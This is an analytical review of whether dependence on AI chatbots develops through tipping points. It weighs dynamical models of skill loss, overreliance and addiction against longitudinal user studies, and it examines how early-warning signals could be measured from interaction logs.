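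When K is below 1, the model has two stable states, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. The skilled state becomes unstable at K = 1. Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people whose skill and delegation fluctuated at random, and average skill collapsed before K reached 1. It stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. They put the threshold at about K = 0.85, where skill fell most steeply.

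Park and colleagues attribute the early collapse to chance fluctuations, which push simulated users over the boundary between the two states before the deterministic tipping point. The collapse would then be a noise-induced shift, and *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) notes that researchers dispute whether early-warning signals are useful for such shifts.

Starting skill may be part of the explanation, along with chance. The simulated people started with a skill of about 0.8, so when K was above 0.8, the AI was better than the average person from the first day. When Park and colleagues ran the equations without randomness, they started skill at 0.95, and it stayed near 1 all the way to K = 1. Changing randomness and starting skill one at a time would show how much each matters.

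They also describe the loss of skill as practically irreversible, and estimate that someone who had lost all skill would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to get back to half. This appears to be a mistake. With their values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, solving the first equation gives about 92 steps, less than half the length of their simulations. Their own sensitivity analysis gives 78 steps for the same ε. The person would have to stop delegating completely, which would be hard, but the equation doesn't imply the centuries of practice they say a society might need.

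Park and colleagues suggest watching measures of skill for critical slowing down. In their equations, a small rise in delegation near the skilled state fades at a rate of γ(1 − K), so recovery slows as AI improves. But the theory requires K to rise slowly, and AI capability increases in jumps when companies release new models. By the paper's estimate, K went from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 to 0.86 for GPT-4, crossing the threshold in one step, and reached 0.96 by April 2025 with GPT-4.1. If the threshold were real and these estimates were right, a warning now would come years late.

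The evidence for the model is thinner than its good fit to data suggests. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate separately for students, doctors, drivers and pilots, using one observed decline for each, and a curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point. They also fitted 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. That fit used only the first equation, so it tested whether skill falls as technology spreads, but not whether lost skill leads to more delegation, which the tipping point depends on. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model, and say that current evidence supports the rates of decline but not the existence of two stable states.

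### Colleagues who stop checking

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) considers people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI answer unchecked, or check it first. Seeing colleagues skip the check makes skipping feel normal, so more people skip it, which makes it feel even more normal.

A simplified version has only two options, skipping the check and being careful. The share of people who skip, u, settles where:

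u = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(su − c)))

Here s is the strength of peer influence and c is the advantage of being careful, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. θ measures how consistently people choose the better option. If θ is very small, they choose almost at random. If it is large, they almost always choose the better option, even if its advantage is slight.

Two stable states require the right-hand side to rise faster than u itself over some range. Its slope is θs·u(1 − u), which is never more than θs/4, so θs has to be greater than 4. Biswas uses θ = 10 and values of s up to 0.6, which makes θs as high as 6. The slope then equals 1 at u = 0.21 and u = 0.79. Rearranging the equation gives the advantage of care at those two points:

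c = su − ln(u/(1 − u))/θ

The result is about 0.26 at the first point and 0.34 at the second. Two stable states exist only if c lies between these values:

| Advantage of care, c | Stable share of people who skip checks |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% |
| 0.30 | 7% or 93% |
| 0.20 | 98% |

Suppose checking gradually becomes less worthwhile, so that c falls from 0.40. The share who skip checking rises slowly to 21% and then, just below c = 0.26, jumps to about 96%. To reverse the jump, c would have to rise above 0.34. This gap between the two thresholds is hysteresis, but it is narrow, less than a tenth of the value of a correct answer. The jump also requires strong peer influence. If s were 0.3, θs would be 3 and there would be no jump at any value of c.

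*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) uses the same equation for couples who stop repairing their quarrels and finds the same limit of 4. The equation is evidently not specific to AI, and whether it applies to AI users depends on how strongly they influence one another, which nobody has measured.

Biswas's full simulation had 400 people with different abilities who learned from experience how far to trust the AI. As s rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of answers that people checked fell smoothly from 29% to 0.2%. Populations ended up in the same place whether they started with low or high trust in AI, even when Biswas tripled θ to 30, so there was no hysteresis. Biswas attributes these results to differences between people, the role of chance in a finite population, and the way the advantage of care keeps changing as people learn. In practice, Biswas expects overreliance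 to build up gradually.

### Populations and individuals

In Wang's and Biswas's models, the population tips, so critical slowing down would appear in population averages but might not appear in one person's log. A casual user in Wang's model becomes dependent at the same rate, 0.33, whether the population is safe or about to tip, so nothing about that user changes beforehand. In Biswas's simplified equation, everyone skips checks with the same probability, and the randomness in each person's choices would hide the small shared fluctuations that slow down.

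Averaging many logs would cancel most of that individual randomness. A company could then, in principle, detect that its users as a whole were recovering more slowly from disturbances and change the product, but it still wouldn't know which users to warn.

The skill-loss model is more promising in this respect, because both stable states remain when we remove peer pressure from Park and colleagues' equations (δ = 0), so one person could tip alone. Krakauer's *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) proposes a model designed for a single user. In it, people build competence by doing tasks themselves and lose it by handing them over, and the temptation to hand over a task rises sharply once competence falls below a certain level. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also includes a fold.

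Krakauer's control parameter is the tool's availability, from 0 to 1. A well-trained user's competence collapses when availability reaches about 0.87 and recovers only when availability falls below about 0.38. Between those levels, two people with the same tool can end up in opposite states because one learned the skill before getting the tool. Availability might change slowly enough for a warning, for instance if an employer allowed AI for a few more tasks every month.

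But competence in this model means performance without the tool, which an AI company's log does not record. The evidence for two stable states is also indirect. Krakauer cites pilots who rarely fly by hand, lose confidence and so rely on the autopilot even more. This is evidence of a feedback loop, but a feedback loop can be too weak to produce a jump. Krakauer suggests a direct test, which is to increase one person's access to a tool until their competence collapses, then reduce it and see whether competence returns only at a much lower level of access. That result would make the rest of the theory much more convincing.

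Differences between people can weaken a population's tipping point even when the loop is strong. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, simulated workers who copy whichever colleagues do better, with or without AI. When they treated everyone as having the average skill, two stable states existed for any benefit of AI between 0.33 and 0.92. When each worker had their own skill, the range shrank to between 0.79 and 0.96. Those still working without AI had stayed in practice, so the general decline in skill gave them less reason to switch. When skills changed fast enough compared with how often people switched, the two states merged into one.

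However, a population can change smoothly even if each of its members changes suddenly. If a thousand users each tipped within a day, but on dates spread over two years, their average use would climb gradually throughout. Biswas's smooth result is therefore evidence against a sudden collapse across a workplace or a platform, but much weaker evidence about any one user.

### Addiction as a second stable state

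Theories of addiction deal with individuals, and some of them do describe it as a second stable state. A common starting point is the cusp catastrophe, a model of how a gradual change in pressure can cause either a smooth response or a jump. *Protection motivation theory and cigarette smoking among vocational high school students* applies it to smoking in China. The behaviour z settles where:

−z³ + yz + x = 0

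x is the pressure toward the behaviour, and y determines whether the response is smooth or abrupt. If y is zero or negative, z rises smoothly with x. If y is 3, there are two stable states whenever x is between −2 and 2. A non-smoker starts only when x rises above 2, and a smoker stops only when x falls below −2. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* uses the cusp to describe responses to stress, and explains that stronger positive feedback makes the response more abrupt.

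In the cusp model, recovery would slow before the jump. With y = 3, the recovery rate of the non-smoking state falls from 6 to zero as x rises from 0 to 2. If chatbot dependence worked this way, an individual's record could contain a warning. Fitting a cusp to a single survey of many people would not show that it does, because light and heavy users could form two clusters without anyone having jumped from one to the other.

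Later models replace the cusp's abstract variables with psychological ones. *Transitions in Smoking Behaviour and the Design of Cessation Schemes* explains changes in smoking with three interacting variables and the same mathematics of attractors. *The Dynamics of Addiction* (Grasman, Grasman and van der Maas, 2016) uses craving C and self-control S, updated weekly. A person drinks more as C − S − E rises above zero, where E is outside restraint such as rules and social norms. E becomes negative when friends encourage drinking. Drinking increases craving, and both drinking and craving wear down self-control. For a range of values of E, someone can be stably free of craving or stably addicted under the same conditions.

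This model has a tipping point for one person, but recovery from small disturbances gives no warning of it. Without cravings, self-control is at its maximum of 0.5, and the person has no urge to drink as long as E is above −0.5. A small craving loses a fifth of its strength every week, whether E is 0.3 or −0.4. When restraint is weaker, a smaller craving is enough to start the person drinking, but cravings too small to do so fade just as quickly. This is because the model switches drinking on at a sharp threshold, whereas the standard theory assumes that forces change smoothly.

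Larger disturbances could still give some warning. Grasman and colleagues include chance cues in their model, such as an invitation to a bar, each of which leads to some drinking. When restraint is weak, a run of cues can set off further drinking, and in their simulation craving fluctuated considerably before it jumped to a stable high level. For a chatbot user, the equivalent might be a few upsetting evenings in a row that lead to a week of heavy use. This pattern resembles flickering more than critical slowing down.

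Cues alone can also cause a shift, called a noise-induced shift. In a simulation of about ten years under constant conditions, clusters of cues repeatedly pushed the person into relapse, and periods with fewer cues brought them back out. The simulation shows that the equations can produce such relapses, but not how common they are, because Grasman and colleagues chose the parameters from plausible assumptions. For example, they assumed that half the maximum drinking eventually produces half the maximum craving.

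### Habits that level off

Research on habits points to a simpler pattern. *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life* summarises five studies in which people repeated a new behaviour, usually involving diet or exercise, once a day for about three months and regularly rated how automatic it felt. Habit strength generally rose quickly at first, then more slowly, and levelled off. The speed varied a lot between people. In *App-Based Habit Building Reduces Motivational Impairments During Studying*, a study of students who used an app to build study habits, 78% of the variation in automaticity was between people rather than within them.

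A habit can level off with only one attractor. If each repetition closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to a maximum, there is no tipping point and no reason for recovery to slow. The change is also fastest at the beginning, so if the gap shrinks by 5% a day, 79% of the change is over after 30 days, about when a detector would have enough daily measurements for its first window.

This is good evidence that repetition alone need not produce a jump, but the studies could easily have missed one. *HabitWalk* notes that researchers have usually chosen the shape of the curve in advance, which limits what they can find. For example, *A Longitudinal Study Examining Physical Activity Habit Formation* was designed to compare a levelling curve with a straight line, and neither contains a jump. An analysis that also allowed jumps would be a fairer test.

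People in these studies had also agreed to build their habits, and none were trying to stop. Someone can open a chatbot automatically every morning without feeling distressed when it is unavailable. A levelling curve may describe how daily use becomes routine, while loss of control follows a different course in a smaller number of people. If dependence is a habit, a user's activity should change most in the first weeks and then settle. If it is a second stable state, use could stay near its old level for months before jumping, and should then be hard to reduce. Distinguishing between these predictions requires repeated measurements of the same people.

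## How does dependence develop in users who have been followed over time?

Researchers have followed chatbot users for between four weeks and about a year. They have mostly found small changes in group averages, which would look much the same whether individual users changed gradually or suddenly. To judge these studies, we therefore need some idea of what evidence for a tipping point would look like.

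### What a tipping point would look like

The most direct evidence of a shift between stable states would be a jump in one person's use or in their score on a dependence scale. The measure would stay near its old level for months, rise sharply within days or weeks, and then stay high. The jump would also have to be out of proportion to its trigger, since a new job can make use jump even in someone with only one stable state.

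Users might also form two clusters, one at low dependence and one at high dependence, with few people in between. These clusters are weak evidence of two distinct states unless researchers see individuals move quickly from one to the other. A single cluster doesn't rule out a second state. If 2% of users were in it, a sample of 100 would contain about two of them, and they would look like outliers.

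Stronger evidence would be users who stay dependent after the cause is removed. Suppose a company makes its chatbot warmer, some users become dependent, and the company then reverses the change. Users with only one stable state should drift back to their old habits, while hysteresis would keep the others dependent. Researchers would have to wait long enough to distinguish slow recovery from no recovery.

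Two or three surveys can't settle the matter. Suppose someone's score on a five-point scale of problematic use rises from 1.5 to 3.5 in a year:

| What happened | Start | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb all year | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Smooth climb from month 7 to month 11 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Jump within one week of month 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Surveys at the start and end give identical results in all three cases. Adding a survey at month 6 rules out the steady climb but can't distinguish a jump from a rise that took four months. It would also miss someone who became dependent in month 2 and recovered by month 5. Three surveys yield only two pairs of consecutive scores per person, far too few to estimate autocorrelation.

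### A month of assigned conversations

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished. Weekly surveys measured emotional dependence and problematic use.

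Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month more dependent than those who used it less, even after adjusting for their earlier scores. The difference was small. One standard deviation more daily use went with 0.10 points more emotional dependence on a five-point scale, and 0.04 points more problematic use. The researchers did not assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, so growing dependence may have led people to talk longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

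The earlier scores came from a survey after the first week of use, so they could miss a good deal of early change. If dependence forms like a habit, with the gap to its final level shrinking by 5% a day, 30% of the change would already have happened by then.

The study produced a daily record of each person's use, the sort of data needed for an early-warning signal. But participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with little change over the month, so most apparently did little more than they were paid to do. The researchers also excluded anyone who skipped the task for three days running, which would remove most people who suddenly lost interest.

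In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 adults to use a commercial assistant for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. A comparison group of 60 carried on as usual. Everyone answered six surveys, about a week apart.

Attachment rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the comparison group. The difference of 33 percentage points is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2 to 64). Dependence rose by about 9% in the active group and 10% in the comparison group, so the assignment had no visible effect on it. About 15% of each group finished with at least one of five symptoms of dependence.

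Withdrawal scores rose by 18% among active users, a statistically significant increase, but they also rose by 16% in the comparison group. Without the comparison group, the increase among active users would look worrying.

It seems that people can grow attached to an assistant over five weeks without becoming dependent on it. One participant cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT. Average attachment in the active group rose throughout the study, but an average can hide individual jumps. Examining each person's six scores separately might reveal a large, lasting jump, but six scores are too few to show whether recovery had slowed beforehand.

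### The densest record so far

Most studies measure users about once a week. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), for example, people talked to a study chatbot once a week for a month and rated it after each session. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers collected ratings from 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking.

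After each of 20 sessions, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. Once a week, they used the same scale to rate their separation distress, meaning how sad they felt when conversations ended. The relationship-seeking versions were rated 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off.

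Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern that researchers also describe in addiction. But separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A straight line fitted to four weekly scores makes that late rise look steady. Participants may simply have noticed how much they would miss that access, which would be a response to changed conditions and would not require any loss of stability.

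The researchers also fitted trends for each person and sorted people into four profiles. They classed 23% as showing signs of "dependency formation" because their liking fell while their distress rose. Even a slight fall and a slight rise could put someone in this group, so the figure doesn't measure how many people became dependent. Liking fell in 41% of participants and distress rose in 68%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% would show both. The observed 23% is lower than that, so it gives no sign of a separate cluster of users.

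The comparison between versions is more informative because participants were randomly assigned to them. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more person fitted the dependency profile. When Kirk and colleagues compared emotional conversations with a warm version against political ones with a cold version, the figure was one in 11. A chatbot's design can therefore make this pattern more likely, although the trends don't show whether anyone developed it suddenly. With 20 ratings of liking and only four of distress, the study has too few ratings to fill even one moving window.

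### One year later

A year after Chandra and colleagues' experiment, Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of its 149 participants again. Those who, at the end of the experiment, had reported stronger motives for using AI now reported more problematic use. Each additional standard deviation of overall motivation was associated with a problematic-use score 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale. All four types of motive (escape, company, entertainment, and practical help) predicted problematic use.

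What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Suh and colleagues estimated that emotional use (managing feelings or overcoming difficulties) accounted for about 60% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, compared with 18% for frequency. Even people with practical motives tended to report more problematic use if they also used AI emotionally.

The 60% is probably too high, because emotional use and problematic use came from the same survey, and the problematic-use scale includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. People who use AI to manage their feelings will score higher on both, partly by definition. Shorter experiments give mixed support. In Kirk and colleagues' study, emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points out of 100 compared with political ones. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence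 after personal conversations than after open-ended ones, though people in the open-ended conversations may have chosen emotional topics.

Suh and colleagues warn of a "drift" toward emotional use, but they measured emotional use only at the follow-up and acknowledge that showing a drift would take repeated measurements. They also measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so their data can't show whether anyone's score rose, gradually or suddenly.

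In a rough check for clusters, the scores form one large group with a thin tail. About 78% of people averaged below 2, seven averaged above the midpoint of 3, and the highest score was 3.9. A small second cluster could easily be missing, though, because the 35 people who did not return were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and more of them had reported a mental health condition (74% compared with 47%).

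Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied people more likely to be at risk. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters and companions, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who used it more intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and disclosed more about themselves. Those who used it mainly for companionship at the start later used it more intensively.

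Zhang and colleagues call these patterns reinforcing, and a tipping point requires this kind of loop. But the evidence for one half of the loop depends on how they measured companionship. When users picked companionship from a list as their main purpose, it predicted later intensity 0.40 standard deviations higher. The link fell to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions of their relationship with the chatbots.

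Even if the loop is real, it looks weak. Someone who was one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start was, other things equal, 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. That looks more like a return toward the average than escalation, although measurement error would also pull extreme scores toward the average. The analysis could not have detected two stable states because it used linear equations, which allow at most one isolated equilibrium.

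People who engaged more with chatbots at follow-up spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. This fits the idea in Wang's model that AI replaces human relationships. But Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced it or people with less company turned to chatbots.

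About a quarter of those who answered the second survey, 108 people, had stopped using Character.AI. Heavier users were more likely to continue, and the odds nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. They may have found it harder to leave or just enjoyed it more. Two surveys can't show whether the 108 people quit gradually or suddenly. Heavier users were also less likely to answer the second survey, so the study lost many of the people whose histories would have been most useful.

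To check their results on well-being, Zhang and colleagues simulated chatbot use between the surveys by blending each person's first and second scores. The method assumes that use changes continuously, so it can't reveal a jump. They recommend that future studies use three or more surveys, frequent short questionnaires or continuous logging.

Chat logs are hard to get because conversations with chatbots are usually private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that wants to identify unhealthy attachments before serious harm occurs, and is instead studying court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Court records could show how quickly things went wrong in a particular case, but they cover only cases that ended badly. Using them to identify warning signs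 therefore risks the prosecutor's fallacy, because the same signs may also appear in users who came to no harm.

The team writes that unhealthy attachment can develop gradually through repeated interactions, with warning signs that are hard to identify. It also notes that many people start using general-purpose chatbots for social and emotional support within a few days. Both could be true of the same person if their purpose in using the chatbot changes quickly and the attachment builds slowly.

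### When the chatbot changes or goes away

Companies sometimes change a chatbot overnight, which comes close to the experiment needed to test for hysteresis. Boles describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two such changes. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which reportedly seemed colder than its predecessor, and the share in ChatGPT forums rose from 20% to 33%. Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

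This is good evidence that some users were attached enough to be hurt, but weaker evidence of how many. Reddit posters are often heavy users, and the share of negative posts can rise simply because unhappy people post more. The reaction was abrupt, but it was a response to an abrupt change.

The posts also don't show how much people kept using the chatbots. If warmth had pushed users past a tipping point, they should keep using the product heavily for some time after it becomes colder. The Norwegian interviews with Replika users are evidence against this, because the grief ended the relationship. But someone who leaves one companion may move to another, and in a single company's records that would look like recovery.

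Kirk and colleagues tested attachment through behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the study. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to it only once, a month earlier. Those who said goodbye also reported more separation distress, averaging 66 points against 36 for those who did not. This supports the questionnaire as a measure of attachment, but a goodbye on the last day can't show how long the distress lasted.

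The five-week experiment comes closest to showing what happens once the cause is removed. Chandra and colleagues asked people to use AI emotionally every day, then stopped asking. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two groups in dependence, problematic use, loneliness or motives. A lasting difference would have suggested that some people could not easily return to their earlier state.

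Its absence is only weak evidence against a tipping point, because dependence had not risen more in the active group during the experiment, so there was little extra dependence that could have persisted. Attachment had risen more, but Suh and colleagues did not compare it a year later. A stronger test would start with people whose dependence had clearly increased while they used a particular design, change only that design, and keep measuring their dependence for months.

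### Losing skills, or not gaining them

Evidence on skill loss is easier to interpret in one respect, because researchers can test what people do without AI instead of asking how they feel about it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies at four Polish centres. They were looking for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, but the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

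The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The study had no randomised comparison group, so the drop may have another cause, such as the season or a difference in which patients were examined without AI.

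Two averages can't show whether skills declined steadily or suddenly. Splitting the data by doctor and month wouldn't help much, because each doctor performed only about 13 unassisted procedures a month. With so few, chance alone would typically move a doctor's monthly detection rate by about 13 percentage points in either direction, twice the size of the overall drop. To detect a sudden decline in one doctor, researchers would need many more procedures or a more precise measure of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) uses a prospective trial to study both gains and losses in skill among doctors with different levels of experience. In such a trial, researchers can choose the measurements in advance instead of relying on existing records.

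*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave students GPT-4 for mathematics problems. The students did better while they had it, but did worse than a control group on later problems without it. Because it had a control group, the experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study. But the students may have learned less during practice, rather than lost a skill they already had.

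A student who never learned algebra had no skilled state to lose, so there was no loss of stability for an early-warning signal to detect. Experienced doctors did have a skilled state to lose, so Krakauer's test of raising and then lowering access to a tool would suit them better.

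## What would have to be recorded from users' interactions, and how would the signals be tested?

No published study appears to have tested early-warning signals on chatbot logs. The nearest equivalent used records from bettermarks, a website where school students practise mathematics. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,401 students who had stopped before finishing their practice. The researchers compared each student's score on every problem with the average score on that problem, then recalculated six indicators as the student's record grew. They counted a warning when an indicator reached an unusual value at least twice in a row, and 88.2% of the students had a warning before they stopped.

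That figure is a sensitivity, and the specificity is unknown because the sample contained only students who dropped out. We don't know how many students who kept practising would have triggered the same warnings. The share could be high, since the analysis checked six indicators after every new problem. Two of the six are also the same measurement, because the return rate is 1 minus the autocorrelation. Each flagged 51.7% of students, and the analysis counted them as two indicators in agreement.

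Saqr and colleagues also found that 78% of the warnings came in the second half of a student's record, which they interpret as a sign of slowing down. Some of this pattern results from the method. The first window needed 50 problems and the average student solved 178, so hardly any warnings could come in the first quarter.

### What to measure

Each kind of dependence would need its own series, and a log leaves out something important about all four:

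| Kind of dependence | Possible series | What the log does not record |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic use | Minutes per day, time between sessions, share of use after midnight | Failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, neglected work |
| Emotional dependence | Share of conversations that are emotional | Distress when the chatbot is unavailable, time with friends |
| Overreliance | Share of answers the user questions or asks the assistant to check | Checking done elsewhere |
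| Skill loss | Share of a task that the user hands over | Tasks done unaided, and how well |

Even the time between sessions is hard to define. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people and found that the average conversation lasted 16.6 hours, presumably because people return to old conversations. Researchers could instead end a session after 30 minutes of inactivity, but the resulting time series would depend on the cut-off they chose.

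Measuring the share of emotional conversations requires software that can classify them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes automated classifiers for emotional cues as imperfect but efficient at large scale. An individual user's share also varies by chance. If someone has four conversations a day and each has a 25% chance of being emotional, the daily share will typically vary by about 22 percentage points even when nothing about the person changes. Weekly averages would reduce this to about 8 points but leave far fewer measurements.

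The log contains only indirect evidence of overreliance. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, searched more than 84,000 conversations about money and health for repeated prompts and requests for clarification. They treat these as signs that a user is having difficulty, not as a direct measure of mental effort. Visible checking needs the same caution. The log records a user asking "are you sure?" but not looking up the answer on a medical website, so users who learn to check elsewhere will appear to check less.

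To measure skill loss, researchers would have to add something like a short monthly test without AI.

A single company's log also omits any use of rival products, which affects every row of the table. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting data from users instead. The panel Wang and colleagues used, for instance, gathers both ChatGPT and Gemini histories.

### How often, and for how long

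If a user's recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.2 per day, autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.82 in daily measurements, but only from about 0 to 0.25 in weekly ones. Weekly questionnaires are therefore a poor source for the early-warning signal, though they can show who became dependent.

The number of measurements matters as much as their spacing. An autocorrelation φ estimated from n points has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of roughly:

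√((1 − φ²)/n)

Suppose autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.7 between two separate windows:

| Points per window | Standard error at 0.5 | Standard error at 0.7 | Standard error of the difference | Size of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.3 standard errors |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 2.5 standard errors |

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this rise about 35% of the time with 50 points per window, and about 80% of the time with 200. But at one point per day, two windows of 200 points take more than 13 months, and someone could become dependent sooner.

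Logs record events to the second, so hourly measurement is possible, but it adds less information than the number of extra values suggests. When a disturbance takes days to fade, each hour's value is nearly the same as the last. Even continuous measurement over the same 50 days would bring the rise to only about 1.6 standard errors. The analyst would also have to remove a strong daily cycle of work and sleep from hourly data.

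Many users would not produce enough data. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Most were active on only a few days, and the high-activity group began at 26 days, or about one day a week. Karnam and colleagues recruited only people with at least 100 conversations, but even they averaged 461 over 714 days, fewer than one a day. The signals would be easiest to calculate for people who already use a chatbot every day, while light users just starting to drift, who would be the most valuable to warn, would be among the hardest to measure.

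### Irregular use and changing products

Autocorrelation measured from one session to the next can rise simply because someone uses a chatbot more often. If a user's recovery rate stays at 0.2 per day but they go from one session every three days to one every day, the autocorrelation rises from 0.55 to 0.82. The mathematics study has this weakness, since a student's next problem could come a minute or a week after the last.

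Daily totals avoid this error, and so does estimating the recovery rate from the actual gaps between sessions. Ashwin and colleagues consider that rate a more fundamental measure than autocorrelation because it doesn't depend on the sampling interval.

The spacing of ratings can affect the result even in a good record. Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring resilience in bursts*, reanalysed the ratings of the man who relapsed after coming off antidepressants. The rise in autocorrelation was statistically significant when they used daily averages (p = 0.03), but narrowly missed significance when they ignored the uneven gaps between his ratings (p = 0.056).

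On a day without use, the number of minutes is zero but the share of conversations that are emotional is undefined, so the two series need different treatment. A chatbot company also can't tell from silence alone whether a user chose to stay away, lost their phone or switched to a competitor. *Digital Phenotyping of Behavioral Instability*, which followed 92 psychiatric patients through their phones, counted zero steps as inactivity if the phone was still sending data, and as missing data if it was not.

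Some gaps in use follow the academic calendar. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examines the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates, who used it less over spring break, the summer and the December holidays. A window that runs from term into a holiday would contain a large change in use unrelated to the user's stability.

Product changes can have a larger effect on the data. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and these suggestions became more prominent after OpenAI released GPT-4o. In a time series of how often people follow suggestions, much of the user base might appear to drift toward overreliance at once. Some users might really have been doing so, but the product had also changed.

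The log would therefore need to include the model version and the date of every major change to the product. Ideally, no window would span such a change. But if a company released a new model every two months, a window could hold only about 60 daily measurements, far short of 200. The company could instead give each new model to a randomly chosen half of its users a month early. The difference between the halves would show how much of the change in the measurements came from the product.

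### Short bursts of questions

The log does not record mood, craving or time with friends, so researchers have to ask about them. Asking frequent questions for two weeks at a time would be easier on participants than doing so for months.

Delecroix and colleagues tested whether such bursts would be enough. They simulated vegetation under slowly rising grazing pressure for 8,000 days, then kept only 1,000 daily measurements, divided into two to eight bursts. Bursts were better for detecting a rise in autocorrelation than the same number of measurements spread across the whole period. They also made it possible to compare early and late conditions, which 1,000 consecutive days could not. Fewer, longer bursts made detection more reliable but delayed the warning.

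Delecroix and colleagues then applied the idea to the man who had come off antidepressants. Two 12-day bursts of up to ten ratings a day, two months apart, would have shown a significant rise in variance before his relapse. They acknowledge that this was a favourable test, because they knew when he relapsed and could choose the bursts accordingly. His dose was also falling steadily, which gave them a reason to expect a gradual loss of stability.

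The simulated bursts were much longer than most people would tolerate, with 500 measurements each when there were two. Asking someone four questions a day for twelve days would yield only 48 measurements, so a moderate rise in that person's autocorrelation would usually go undetected. When the simulation included a regular cycle, bursts that ignored it performed worse, so a student's answers from exam week should not be compared with answers from a holiday.

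A sensible design for a chatbot study would log use continuously and add a two-week burst of questions every three months. The answers could show, for example, whether a longer run of late-night sessions came with worse moods or just with a new project.

### Outages as experiments

Chatbot outages offer an unusual opportunity to measure recovery directly, because a day-long outage disrupts many people's use at a known time and for a reason unrelated to their lives. No published study appears to have used them this way.

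An analyst would estimate how much each person would normally have used the chatbot on the days after the outage, then subtract that from their actual use. If someone came back and spent 60 minutes more than usual, the excess three days later would be 3 minutes with a recovery rate of 1 per day and 33 minutes with a rate of 0.2. If the same person took longer to settle after each successive outage, that would be direct evidence of slowing.

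Only a large change would be visible in one person after a single outage. If the recovery rate fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the curves for the two rates would differ by at most about 11 minutes, and many people's daily use varies by more than that. Averaging over thousands of users would reveal smaller changes, but only in the group as a whole.

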